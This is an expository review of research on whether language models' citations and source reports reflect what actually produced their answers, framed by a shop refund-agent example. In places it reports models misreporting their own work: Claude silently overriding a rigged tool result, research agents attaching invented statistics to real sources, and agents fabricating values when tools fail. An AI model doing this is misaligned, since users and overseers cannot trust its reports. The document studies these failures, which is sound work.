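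Earlier researchers had averaged over many examples to draw up a fixed list of retrieval heads for each model. To compare the two approaches, Lin and colleagues ran each step once to see which heads were retrieving, switched those heads off, and generated the token again. Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had switched off 20 heads. Other heads started retrieving, including several from the fixed list, but they didn't make up for the loss. Switching off the same number of heads from the fixed list did much less damage. The comparison favors the heads picked at each step, since they are by definition the ones active at that token. Still, an investigator who checked only the fixed list could miss the head that carried "60".

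The fixed list isn't useless, though. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, picked 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and masked them while the model answered questions about contexts of 32,000 tokens:

| Heads masked | Score with the chosen heads masked | Median score with random heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 48.2 |

These heads mostly match words. In Llama, they tend to give weight to whatever comes right after a word in the context that also appears in the question. This helps to explain where they fail. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of five statements, each of which passed a value on to a new variable. Matching words from the question led only to the first statement. When Ma and colleagues added all five statements to the short selection that Llama reread, its score rose from 35.8 to 98.8. Llama could combine the statements,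 but the heads hadn't selected them all. In the refund case, heads like these could link the customer's word "refund" to D1 or D2, but also to any other page that mentions refunds.

Lin and colleagues suggest that if no retrieval heads are active while a model states a fact, the model may be making it up. It may also have recalled a true fact from training, or paraphrased a document, which their strict definition leaves out because it counts only exact copies. On questions that require several facts, they used a looser measure, the share of a head's attention that goes to the supporting passages, and again found that the active heads changed from token to token.

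### Copying against recall

When a document contradicts what a model learned, some attention heads promote the document's answer and others promote the learned one. An earlier study called the second group factual recall heads, which suggests that they retrieve knowledge from the weights. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that interpretation.

The prompts contain a false statement, for example that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then begin the same sentence again for the model to finish. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers made two of the supposed recall heads give the false word ten times as much weight, true answers rose to 5,274. Boosting random heads in the same layers didn't have this effect.

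Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statements with true ones. Boosting the heads made the share of correct answers fall below 70%, so the heads evidently suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true.

A second result casts doubt on the recall. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Toyota Camry" contains the name of its maker. With the boost, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the rest. Much of what had looked like recall was probably copying from another part of the prompt. The gap was much smaller in Pythia 6.9B, so the larger model probably did recall more.

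A head's role also varied with the subject. One head in Pythia favored the false word when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a researcher looking only at averages would have ignored it.

An investigator therefore can't look up a "recall head" in an earlier paper and treat its activity as a sign that the model answered from memory. Both models are old, and the prompts asked for single words. These tests, like others that rely on a contradiction between the context and the weights, also provide little evidence about a case such as the refund, where the two may agree.

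### How Llama comes to add a citation

The shop's agent cited D2, but the causes of that citation inside the model may differ from the causes of the answer. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for the causes of citations in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model short factual questions, each with a single document, and told it to cite the document only if it had used it. In one version of each question, the document contained the answer, for example that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. In the other, the document was an unrelated sentence of the same form and length. They then compared the model's likelihood of producing an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with its likelihood of producing a period.

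They found no single "citation head". Many components contribute, in roughly three stages:

- **Early layers.** The first feed-forward network enriches the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both versions, but patching the vector at that word is enough to restore or break the citation.
- **Middle layers.** Dozens of small contributions accumulate between layers 10 and 20. Corrupting one head, number 8 in layer 15, removes more than 60% of the citation behavior, but restoring any single head usually brings back only 10% to 30%.
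- **Late layers.** At the end of the answer, a few components raise the bracket's score above the period's.

When a behavior is easy to break and hard to restore, several components may all be needed to produce it. Corrupting other heads can then also have a large effect, and the percentages can add up to more than 100, so the 60% is not that head's share of the behavior.

The model's vector for the answer was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss think this suggests that Llama may produce citations by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, Llama could cite a page that had no effect on the answer. But they didn't trace how Llama produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

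The evidence for name matching also has a weakness. The unrelated document names a different country, so the two versions differ both in whether the names match and in whether the document answers the question. Patching can't show which of these differences the components respond to. A better test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. If the same components responded to it as they do to the supporting document, the case for simple matching would be much stronger.

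The researchers next scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying some by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and multiplying others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. With so few spurious citations, the true removal rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%.

They then tried the first kind of adjustment on 6,808 of the multi-document HotpotQA questions. The strict measure required the model to cite every document it needed and no others, and its success rate rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some answers failed only because of their format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets. On the simpler questions, turning the components up had produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. The components seem to have more effect on how readily Llama cites than on which document it picks.

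These results come from one model, and the patching used a single sentence template. The tests identify components but not the paths between them, which would require path patching. Because the tests compare a bracket with a period, they also can't distinguish a component that promotes the citation from one that only delays the end of the sentence. In the refund case, the study gives a reason not to infer that the shop's model took "60" from D2 just because it cited that page, but it can't show what that model did.

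### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A head's output or a residual stream vector mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to split such a vector into parts called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, or feature, that the autoencoder learned in training, and each f is the strength of that feature in this vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero, which is why the method is called sparse. The features come without names, so people or other models label them by looking at texts in which they are active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labeling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

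An attribution graph connects the features that were active in a single run. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected others and, through them, the output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied one to a run in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

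In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both fed into the final answer, but the first had the stronger effect. Claude had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

Because the researchers had rigged the tool, they knew that 491 couldn't have come from its result. This checks only where the answer came from, not the route that the graph shows. If the tool had worked, both sources would have given 491, and the researchers couldn't have told from the answer which one the model had used.

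A graph also leaves part of the computation unexplained. The features never add up exactly to the original vector, and the unlabeled remainder can affect the output. The remainder's size varies from case to case, so anyone who presents a graph should report it. The arrows are estimates based on gradients, so it is best to confirm the important ones by patching.

### Putting activations into words

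Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. One of them, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and is usually a fine-tuned copy of that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each token of the original text, and that software inserts the activations into these placeholders. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training an oracle on about a million examples, which took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

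An investigator could give an activation oracle the activations from the refund message and ask which page the figure came from. But the oracle's reply is generated text and may be wrong or vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports an earlier test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activation, so a reply that doesn't mention D1 would prove little.

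A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

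Both errors are mean squared distances. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. The score covers only the vectors in a single layer, so 0.8 wouldn't mean that the descriptions explain 80% of the computation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found evidence that reconstructing activations may not be enough to reproduce a model's behavior. For example, whether a policy page gives 30 or 60 days might account for very little of the variation but still determine whether the agent grants a refund.

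The descriptions often contain false details. One named a particular chronicle, but the text discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the output. While Claude was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

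Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set up a test where they knew the cause. They gave Qwen3 8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the right option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. Another model then read the autoencoder's description of the activation at the last square and had to say whether the square had influenced the answer. Its performance stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which is needed to identify a cause.

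Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that an agent made up a value because a tool was broken. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records", and about 1% of honest transcripts produced false alarms. But the results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a broader test on behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They collected many such edits, including ones that had little effect, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the original transcript whether each would change the behavior. In some trials, Claude could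 also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or sparse features. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene in the model, so the result isn't evidence against patching. The same kinds of tools had also helped in earlier tests to uncover behavior that researchers had trained into a model. In those tests, a suspicious concept that wasn't in the prompt often showed up in the activations. In the refund case, however, the 60-day rule is in the prompt, so a description of the activations would probably mention it whether or not it caused the refund. The description might give the developer an idea to test,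 but the developer can test it much better by editing the pages and running the agent again.

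## Checking the citations a model writes

The shop's agent cited D2 for the 60-day rule. Most published citation scores measure only whether a cited document supports a statement, not whether the document helped produce the statement.

### Scoring support

Researchers usually report two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

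Suppose that two sentences in a refund message need a source. The first gives the 60-day rule and cites D1, D2 and D3, the shipping note. The second promises that the money will go back to the customer's card and cites nothing. One of the two sentences has support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations are good, so precision is 67%. The F1 score combines the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

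Here it is 57%.

Long reports contain too many claims for people to check, so most studies use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a claim follows from a source. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, counted a claim as supported if the probability was at least 0.5. In one set of reports, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of supported claims from 67% to 49%.

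Chaganti also ran a second entailment model on the same 9,226 claims. The two models' totals were 51% and 52%, but they disagreed on a quarter of the individual claims. A whole system's score therefore depends less on the choice of entailment model than the verdict on a single citation does, but an auditor investigating one refund needs the verdict on the individual citation.

Human checkers also disagree with each other. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had graduate students label 50 sentences from research reports as correct or as having a particular fault. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 between pairs of students, and 0.62 between the students' final labels and those of an automatic method that uses GPT-5 mini as the judge. The method chose the same label as the students for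 76% of the sentences. Automatic judges do worse when a statement depends on several sources at once. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which the accuracy of such judges fell to about 50% in complex cases.

### How well research agents cite

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several agents search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open systems on a common benchmark. On 20 of its tasks, citation recall was:

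| System | Citation recall |
|---|---|
| AI-Q, from Nvidia | 58.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% |

To find out where the errors began, the researchers compared each agent's text with what that agent had received from the others. They sorted the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the agent relied on a note that had no source attached.
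- **Uncited output:** the agent had a source for the sentence but left out the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent cited only some of the sources it needed.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the reference numbers of another agent's internal notes, which a reader can't open.

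The researchers traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final text. Their method works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent whose text fails the check. If a note-taking agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then attaches the wrong citation to it, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. In a separate check of sampled sentences, AI-Q's note-taking agent made mistakes in 70.8% and its orchestrator in 30.9%.

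Two small changes seemed to help AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, each change raised recall from 64.5% to almost 70% and precision from 87.6% to between 91% and 94%. The standard errors of the recall figures are three to four points, so some of the recall gain could be due to chance.

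Chaganti studied a much smaller agent, a model with 4 billion weights running on a laptop. For each of 63 recent research papers, the agent received the title and abstract as a question and wrote a short report with citations. When it was given the first 400 characters of every source, 45% of its cited claims had support, and with 1,500 characters, 58% did. Chaganti also replaced the search results with the sources each paper had cited. This raised the share of supported claims from 37% to 58%, which still left about 42% unsupported.

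The agent could support its claims better and still miss the right papers. The search had found only 43% of the papers that the human authors cited, and showing the agent more of each source couldn't make up for the missing ones. Chaganti multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of the human authors' cited papers that the agent also cited. With search results, this combined score never rose above 0.22.

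Statements that combine several facts are hard to cite fully, even when all the sources are available. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to check the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych gave ten models questions with known evidence and examined only the correct answers. When one document was enough, models with at least 3 billion weights cited it more than 96% of the time. On questions that needed a chain of two to four facts, the same models cited between 44% and 76% of the necessary documents. They mostly cited the document that contained the words of the answer and left out those that supported the earlier steps.

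Leaving out the document about Kinshasa is a failure for a reader who wants to verify the answer. But the shorter citation may accurately show what caused the answer, because a model that learned in training that Kinshasa is the capital might give the same date without that document.

### What a passed check proves

If D2 passes a support check, a reader who opens it should find the 60-day rule there, unless the judge made an error. D2 might still be out of date. The check also doesn't show how the model arrived at the rule, because the judge only compares a statement with a source. Chaganti and some other researchers call the share of supported claims "faithfulness", but it measures citation correctness.

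Software can raise support scores without any information about how the model produced its answer. In one of Chaganti's experiments, the software looked for weakly supported claims in finished reports and attached new citations to them, raising support from 44% to 67%. It chose sources that fit claims already written, so the new citations can't have affected those claims.

Buchmann and Gurevych compared the citations that models wrote with citations from other methods, including Dragon, a search program that looks for texts with related meanings and has no access to the model's internal values. For three of the four models, Dragon found the necessary documents more reliably than any other single method, including the model's own citations. That makes it a good tool for a customer who wants to verify a claim.

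The sentences that affect a model's output often support it too. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) used ContextCite, which scores sentences by the effect of removing them, to choose citations for Llama 3.1 8B. A GPT-4o judge scored the citations for support, giving an F1 of 64% with 32 removals per statement and 69% with 256. This overlap doesn't help with cases where a sentence affects the output without supporting it, or with a refund that two pages support equally well.

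### Planting words in another passage

Removing the cited document gives no clear result when the same fact is also in another document or in the model's weights. Wallat and colleagues instead tested whether they could make the citation move while the answer stayed the same. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a question and several passages, and record its answer and citations.
2. Copy a few words from the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
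3. Run the model again and see whether it now cites the altered passage.

The original source stays in the context. The copied words, such as "Emperor penguin", should be too short to support anything by themselves. If the model cites a passage only because it contains those words, Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign of post-rationalization.

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and each came with five passages. Results depended heavily on where they planted the words:

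| Altered passage | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for a different statement | 55% |
| Chosen at random | 12% |

The often-quoted finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from a study that counted only runs in which the original statement appeared again. Those made up 63% to 70% of all runs.

### The missing control

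The experiment had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with one:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, which was told to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence of the answer, the four consecutive words with the most letters were copied to the end of another passage, and the model was run again. The sentence in the new answer that best matched the original was then checked to see which passage it cited.

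One of the questions was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman television series and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4.

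How much the control adds depends on where the words are planted. In the main version of the test, they are planted in a passage that the search returned but the model didn't cite for that sentence. Deleting them restores the original input exactly. Because the software always picked the most probable token, the control run has to reproduce the original answer, which makes the control rate zero by design.

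The results are quite different for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in the answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had picked passages that the model already cited. Planting therefore made citations of these passages less common, so the high rate after planting is not by itself evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

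A third version replaces an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question before planting the words. This version needed new control runs without the planted words, in which the model and three others based on it cited the unrelated passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

In the main version, the citation moved to the altered passage at these rates:

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
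|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan give their rate as roughly one citation in seven, although the combined count, 145 of 1,123, is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the two researchers can't tell which difference explains its lower rate.

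Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found on the same dataset. The missing control can't explain the gap, because the control for uncited passages is zero if the software adds no randomness. Counting only answers in which the words reappear can't explain it either. The words reappeared in 60% to 74% of Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, so the same rule would raise their figure to only about 20%. The models and citation formats also differ. Command R+ writes the whole answer without citations and then rewrites it with them, which may make a citation less likely to match whatever produced the statement.

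### Training on correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which software checks the agent's final answer against a known one and rewards a match. Nothing in such a reward depends on whether the citations are faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had all started from the same Qwen model:

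| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did significantly better than the original model. R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth, but not when the researchers used the version with unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

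The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. That rules out a large improvement, but 7 points is half the original rate on Natural Questions, where Search-R1's result is compatible with anything from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

The agents also couldn't search. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching wouldn't affect the comparison, but the agents' developers had trained them to search several times and to write in another format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. How these agents cite documents they found themselves remains unknown.

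### What a moved citation shows

Suppose an investigator adds the words "orders up to 60 days" to D3, the shipping note, and the agent's citation moves from D2 to D3. This change does not by itself show that the original citation of D2 was unfaithful.

D2 still contains the refund rule and D3 still doesn't, so a model that kept track of where its statement came from would still cite D2. The switch suggests that the model writes its answer and then looks for a passage with matching words. If so, it probably chose D2 the same way, and the citation shows only where similar words appear. Van Dort and Heuss's finding that Llama may cite by matching names fits this account.

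But the planted words also change what the model reads. Khan and Bhuyan told it to answer from the passages, and passage 4 now contained part of the answer. They concede that citing that passage could count as following the instruction, and they haven't checked individual cases to see how often this happened. The model may have copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from passage 4 in the second run. The new citation would then correctly identify a cause of the new sentence but would provide no evidence about the first run. Wallat and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

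The second citation doesn't support the model's claim, whatever caused it, because a summary of a television episode followed by four stray words doesn't establish who played the Joker in a film. The probe therefore does show that a few words can lead a model to cite a source that doesn't back up its claim.

The probe shows much less about the first citation. The article about Ledger supports the answer and may well have helped produce it. Even if the model chose the citation by matching words, it could have landed on the document it had used. The probe never tests whether the article affected the first answer, which could be done by removing the article, for example.

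A citation that doesn't change when fragments are planted is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A model could answer from memory and then cite a passage that really supports the answer. Planted fragments wouldn't change that citation, but it would still be a post-rationalization. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of the share of unfaithful citations, which could be higher or lower.

Two changes to the probe would make its results easier to interpret. The investigator could add a sentence that contains the words but gives no rule, such as "This note does not cover refunds for orders up to 60 days old." If the citation still moves to D3, the model was probably not just following an instruction to use the passages. The investigator could also plant a different figure, such as 50 days. If the message then gives the period as 50 days, the model is taking content from the planted words, and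 it may have done so in the original probe too.

### Rewarding citations that matter

Since rewards for correct answers don't seem to improve citations, some researchers have built citation into the training itself. Chuang and colleagues developed SelfCite, which scores a citation by what happens to the statement when the cited text is missing and when nothing else is available:

reward = log p(statement | cited text only) − log p(statement | context without the cited text)

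The first term is high if the cited text is sufficient. The second is low, which raises the reward, if the cited text is necessary. With the earlier probabilities for the refund (0.9 with D1, D2 or both, and 0.2 with neither), the possible citations would score as follows:

| Cited | Probability with the cited text only | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
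| D2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.50 |
| D1 and D2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| D1, D2 and D3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

The reward favors citing both policy pages, which is reasonable when either would have been enough. Adding the shipping note doesn't lower the reward, so a model can pad its citations. If the model learned the policy in training, all five rewards are close to zero, for the same reason that removal scores are.

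Chuang and colleagues applied the reward in two ways to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could already write citations. In the simpler one, the model writes ten possible citations for each statement and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. They also used the winning citations as training examples, so that the model would learn to prefer them to its original ones. On LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents, the citation F1 was:

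| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten | 77.5 |
| After training | 77.9 |
| Both together | 79.1 |

The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text instead of better text. Its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers then added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training examples, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. With this change, F1 rose to 71.5.

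These scores come from GPT-4o's judgments of support, so they show that SelfCite improved support. When the software picks the best of ten candidate citations, it also picks the one with the strongest measured effect on the statement, so this step improves causal contribution by design. Chuang and colleagues report no separate test of causal contribution for the trained model writing citations by itself. That model may have learned to find the text that affected its statement, or it may just have become better at recognizing text that supports the statement.

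### Building citation into the model

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes LoDIT, a method that labels each document with a rare token such as "AA" or "BB". As the model writes, LoDIT records at each step the raw scores the model gives these labels, before the model converts the scores to probabilities. The model doesn't write the labels themselves. LoDIT cites a document if the document's label scores above 3 on more than 75% of the tokens in a sentence.

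An untrained model's label scores are unreliable because they depend on the order of the documents and on how common each label is in ordinary text. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 examples with known citations. The target score for a document's label was 4 if the document was in the correct citation, 2 if it was in the context but not in the correct citation, and −2 if it wasn't in the context.

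They compared LoDIT with the same Llama model trained on an existing dataset, Trust-Align. An overall score, which averages the quality of answers, refusals and citations, was higher for LoDIT on all three test sets. The citation scores alone were mixed:

| Test set | LoDIT | Trust-Align training |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| QAMPARI | 41.9 | 51.1 |
| ELI5 | 53.3 | 39.9 |

LoDIT's training included two more datasets, which may account for some of the difference. Support improved on one test set and fell on the others.

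Albarede and colleagues write that the label scores capture an explicit causal influence of each document on the answer, but they don't demonstrate this. The training targets come from citations that someone judged to be correct, so the model learns to give high scores to documents that ought to support the sentence. Although the scores come from inside the model, they can still reflect a judgment about which documents support the sentence rather than which ones influenced it. Showing causal influence would require removing the highest-scoring documents and measuring how the sentence changes, and they report no such test of LoDIT's citations.

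An ordinary model represents the citation marker "[2]" in much the same way whatever document 2 contains. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's vector with the average of the vectors for all the tokens in document 2. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the model compares its current internal vector with each document's average vector and picks the closest match. Training also increases the attention from later words to earlier citation markers.

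On ALCE, a benchmark made up of the same three test sets, the average citation F1 was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for Front, the best earlier method in the comparison. The average correctness score rose from 20.7 to 24.3. When the researchers put the ordinary markers back, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8, so the document averages matter.

An entailment model called TRUE produced the citation scores, so they measure how well the cited documents support the sentences, not whether the documents caused them. The design gives little reason to expect a causal improvement for the sentence that carries the citation, because the model adds the marker after writing that sentence and picks a document for its similarity. If the marker's new vector makes a document more influential, it will affect the sentences that follow. D1 and D2 are both about the refund period, so their averages would also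 be similar, and a small difference in vocabulary might decide which one the agent cites.

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their planting probe to an agent's training and penalizing the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would probably make citations harder to manipulate, which is useful if outsiders can edit some of the documents. But an agent could avoid every penalty by answering from memory and then citing the passage that best supports the answer. Rewarding the agent for citing passages that contributed to its answer would require documents with invented facts, so that it could get the answer only by reading them. The training software could then remove the cited passage and check that the agent no longer gives the same answer.

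## Checking what a model says about its sources

The shop's developer could ask the agent where it got the 60 days. The agent might reply that the figure came from the FAQ page. That reply is a source report, and it can be false even though D2 supports the 60-day rule.

In their experiment with one-sentence documents about Paris and Tokyo, Afendulev and colleagues also asked the models for source reports. After each answer, a model had to say whether it came from the document ("context") or from what the model already knew ("knowledge"). The researchers considered three things that the report might depend on:

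1. the document, which the model might read again when asked;
2. the model's parametric knowledge, against which it might judge the answer;
3. traces in the key-value cache, left there while the model was answering.

They told these apart by editing the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source.

### Moving the trace from one run to another

A model that reads "The capital of France is Tokyo" answers "Tokyo" and then reports "context" as its source. The researchers deleted the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with entries for a sentence about another country's capital, but kept the entries for the question and answer. All four models still reported "context" every time, though they could quote the replacement sentence when asked. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a sentence that gives Paris as the capital also never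 changed its report from "knowledge" to "context".

So the models weren't rereading the document to produce the report. The document may still have affected the answer, because the entries for the question and answer already contained information from it.

The researchers then moved those entries between runs:

1. In the first run, the document is "The capital of France is Paris." The model answers "Paris" and would report "context".
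2. In the second run, the document is "Snow melted slowly on the hills." The model also answers "Paris" but would report "knowledge".
3. The researchers copy the first run's keys and values for the question and answer into the second run. The two documents have the same number of tokens, so the copied entries fit exactly.
4. They ask for the source in the second run, where the document is still the one about snow. The model now reports "context".

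When the cached trace from a run with a supporting sentence was copied into a run with a sentence about snow, the model attributed "Paris" to the snow sentence. This happened in every eligible pair of runs, in all four models. With the reverse transplant, a model that had the supporting sentence in its context reported "knowledge". Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. The answer and the weights were the same before and after the transplant, so judging the answer against parametric knowledge can't fully explain the report, but the cached trace can.

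In the two smaller models, the researchers also changed the trace directly by shifting the cached values:

v′ = v ± α·d

Here d is the average difference between the values in runs with a supporting document and in runs with an irrelevant one. A shift of three times this difference (α = 3) reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At its natural size (α = 1), the shift never reversed more than 43%. A test without amplification was more convincing. Copying only the parts of the keys and values that lie along such directions reversed 97.9% of reports in one model and 100% in the other.

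Finally, they applied the shift to the values while the model was reading the question and writing its answer. The instructions always favored the source that the shift worked against. Shifting toward memory switched 71% of answers in one model and 51% in the other, for example from "Tokyo", the document's answer, to "Paris". Shifting toward the document switched 85% and 73%. Random shifts switched at most 4% of answers, except in one condition, where they switched 24%. The trace is therefore connected to the model's choice of source as well as to its later report.

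### What the trace might record

None of this shows that the reports are true. The trace might record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was there to use. A simple rule, "report 'context' if the document contains the answer", gives the expected report for all four kinds of document:

| Document | Answer | Model's report | Rule's report | Actual source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
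| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | context | context | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | knowledge | knowledge | Memory |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | knowledge | knowledge | Memory |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | context | context | Unknown |

The source is in doubt only in the last row. The model's report of its source would be most useful there, but nobody knows whether the answer "context" is correct. The refund case belongs in that row if the model learned the shop's policy in training.

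The timing of the trace also leaves unclear whether it records what was available or what the model chose. In three of the four models, copying the entries for the question alone reversed at least 75% of reports, while copying those for the answer alone reversed at most 3%. Most of the trace therefore forms before the model has written anything, which would fit a record of what was available. But a model computes the first word of its answer at the last position before that word, and the researchers counted this position as part of the question, so the trace could equally be a record of the choice.

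Steering a model during its answer doesn't settle the question either, because a signal that means "there is a relevant document here" could well make the model use the document.

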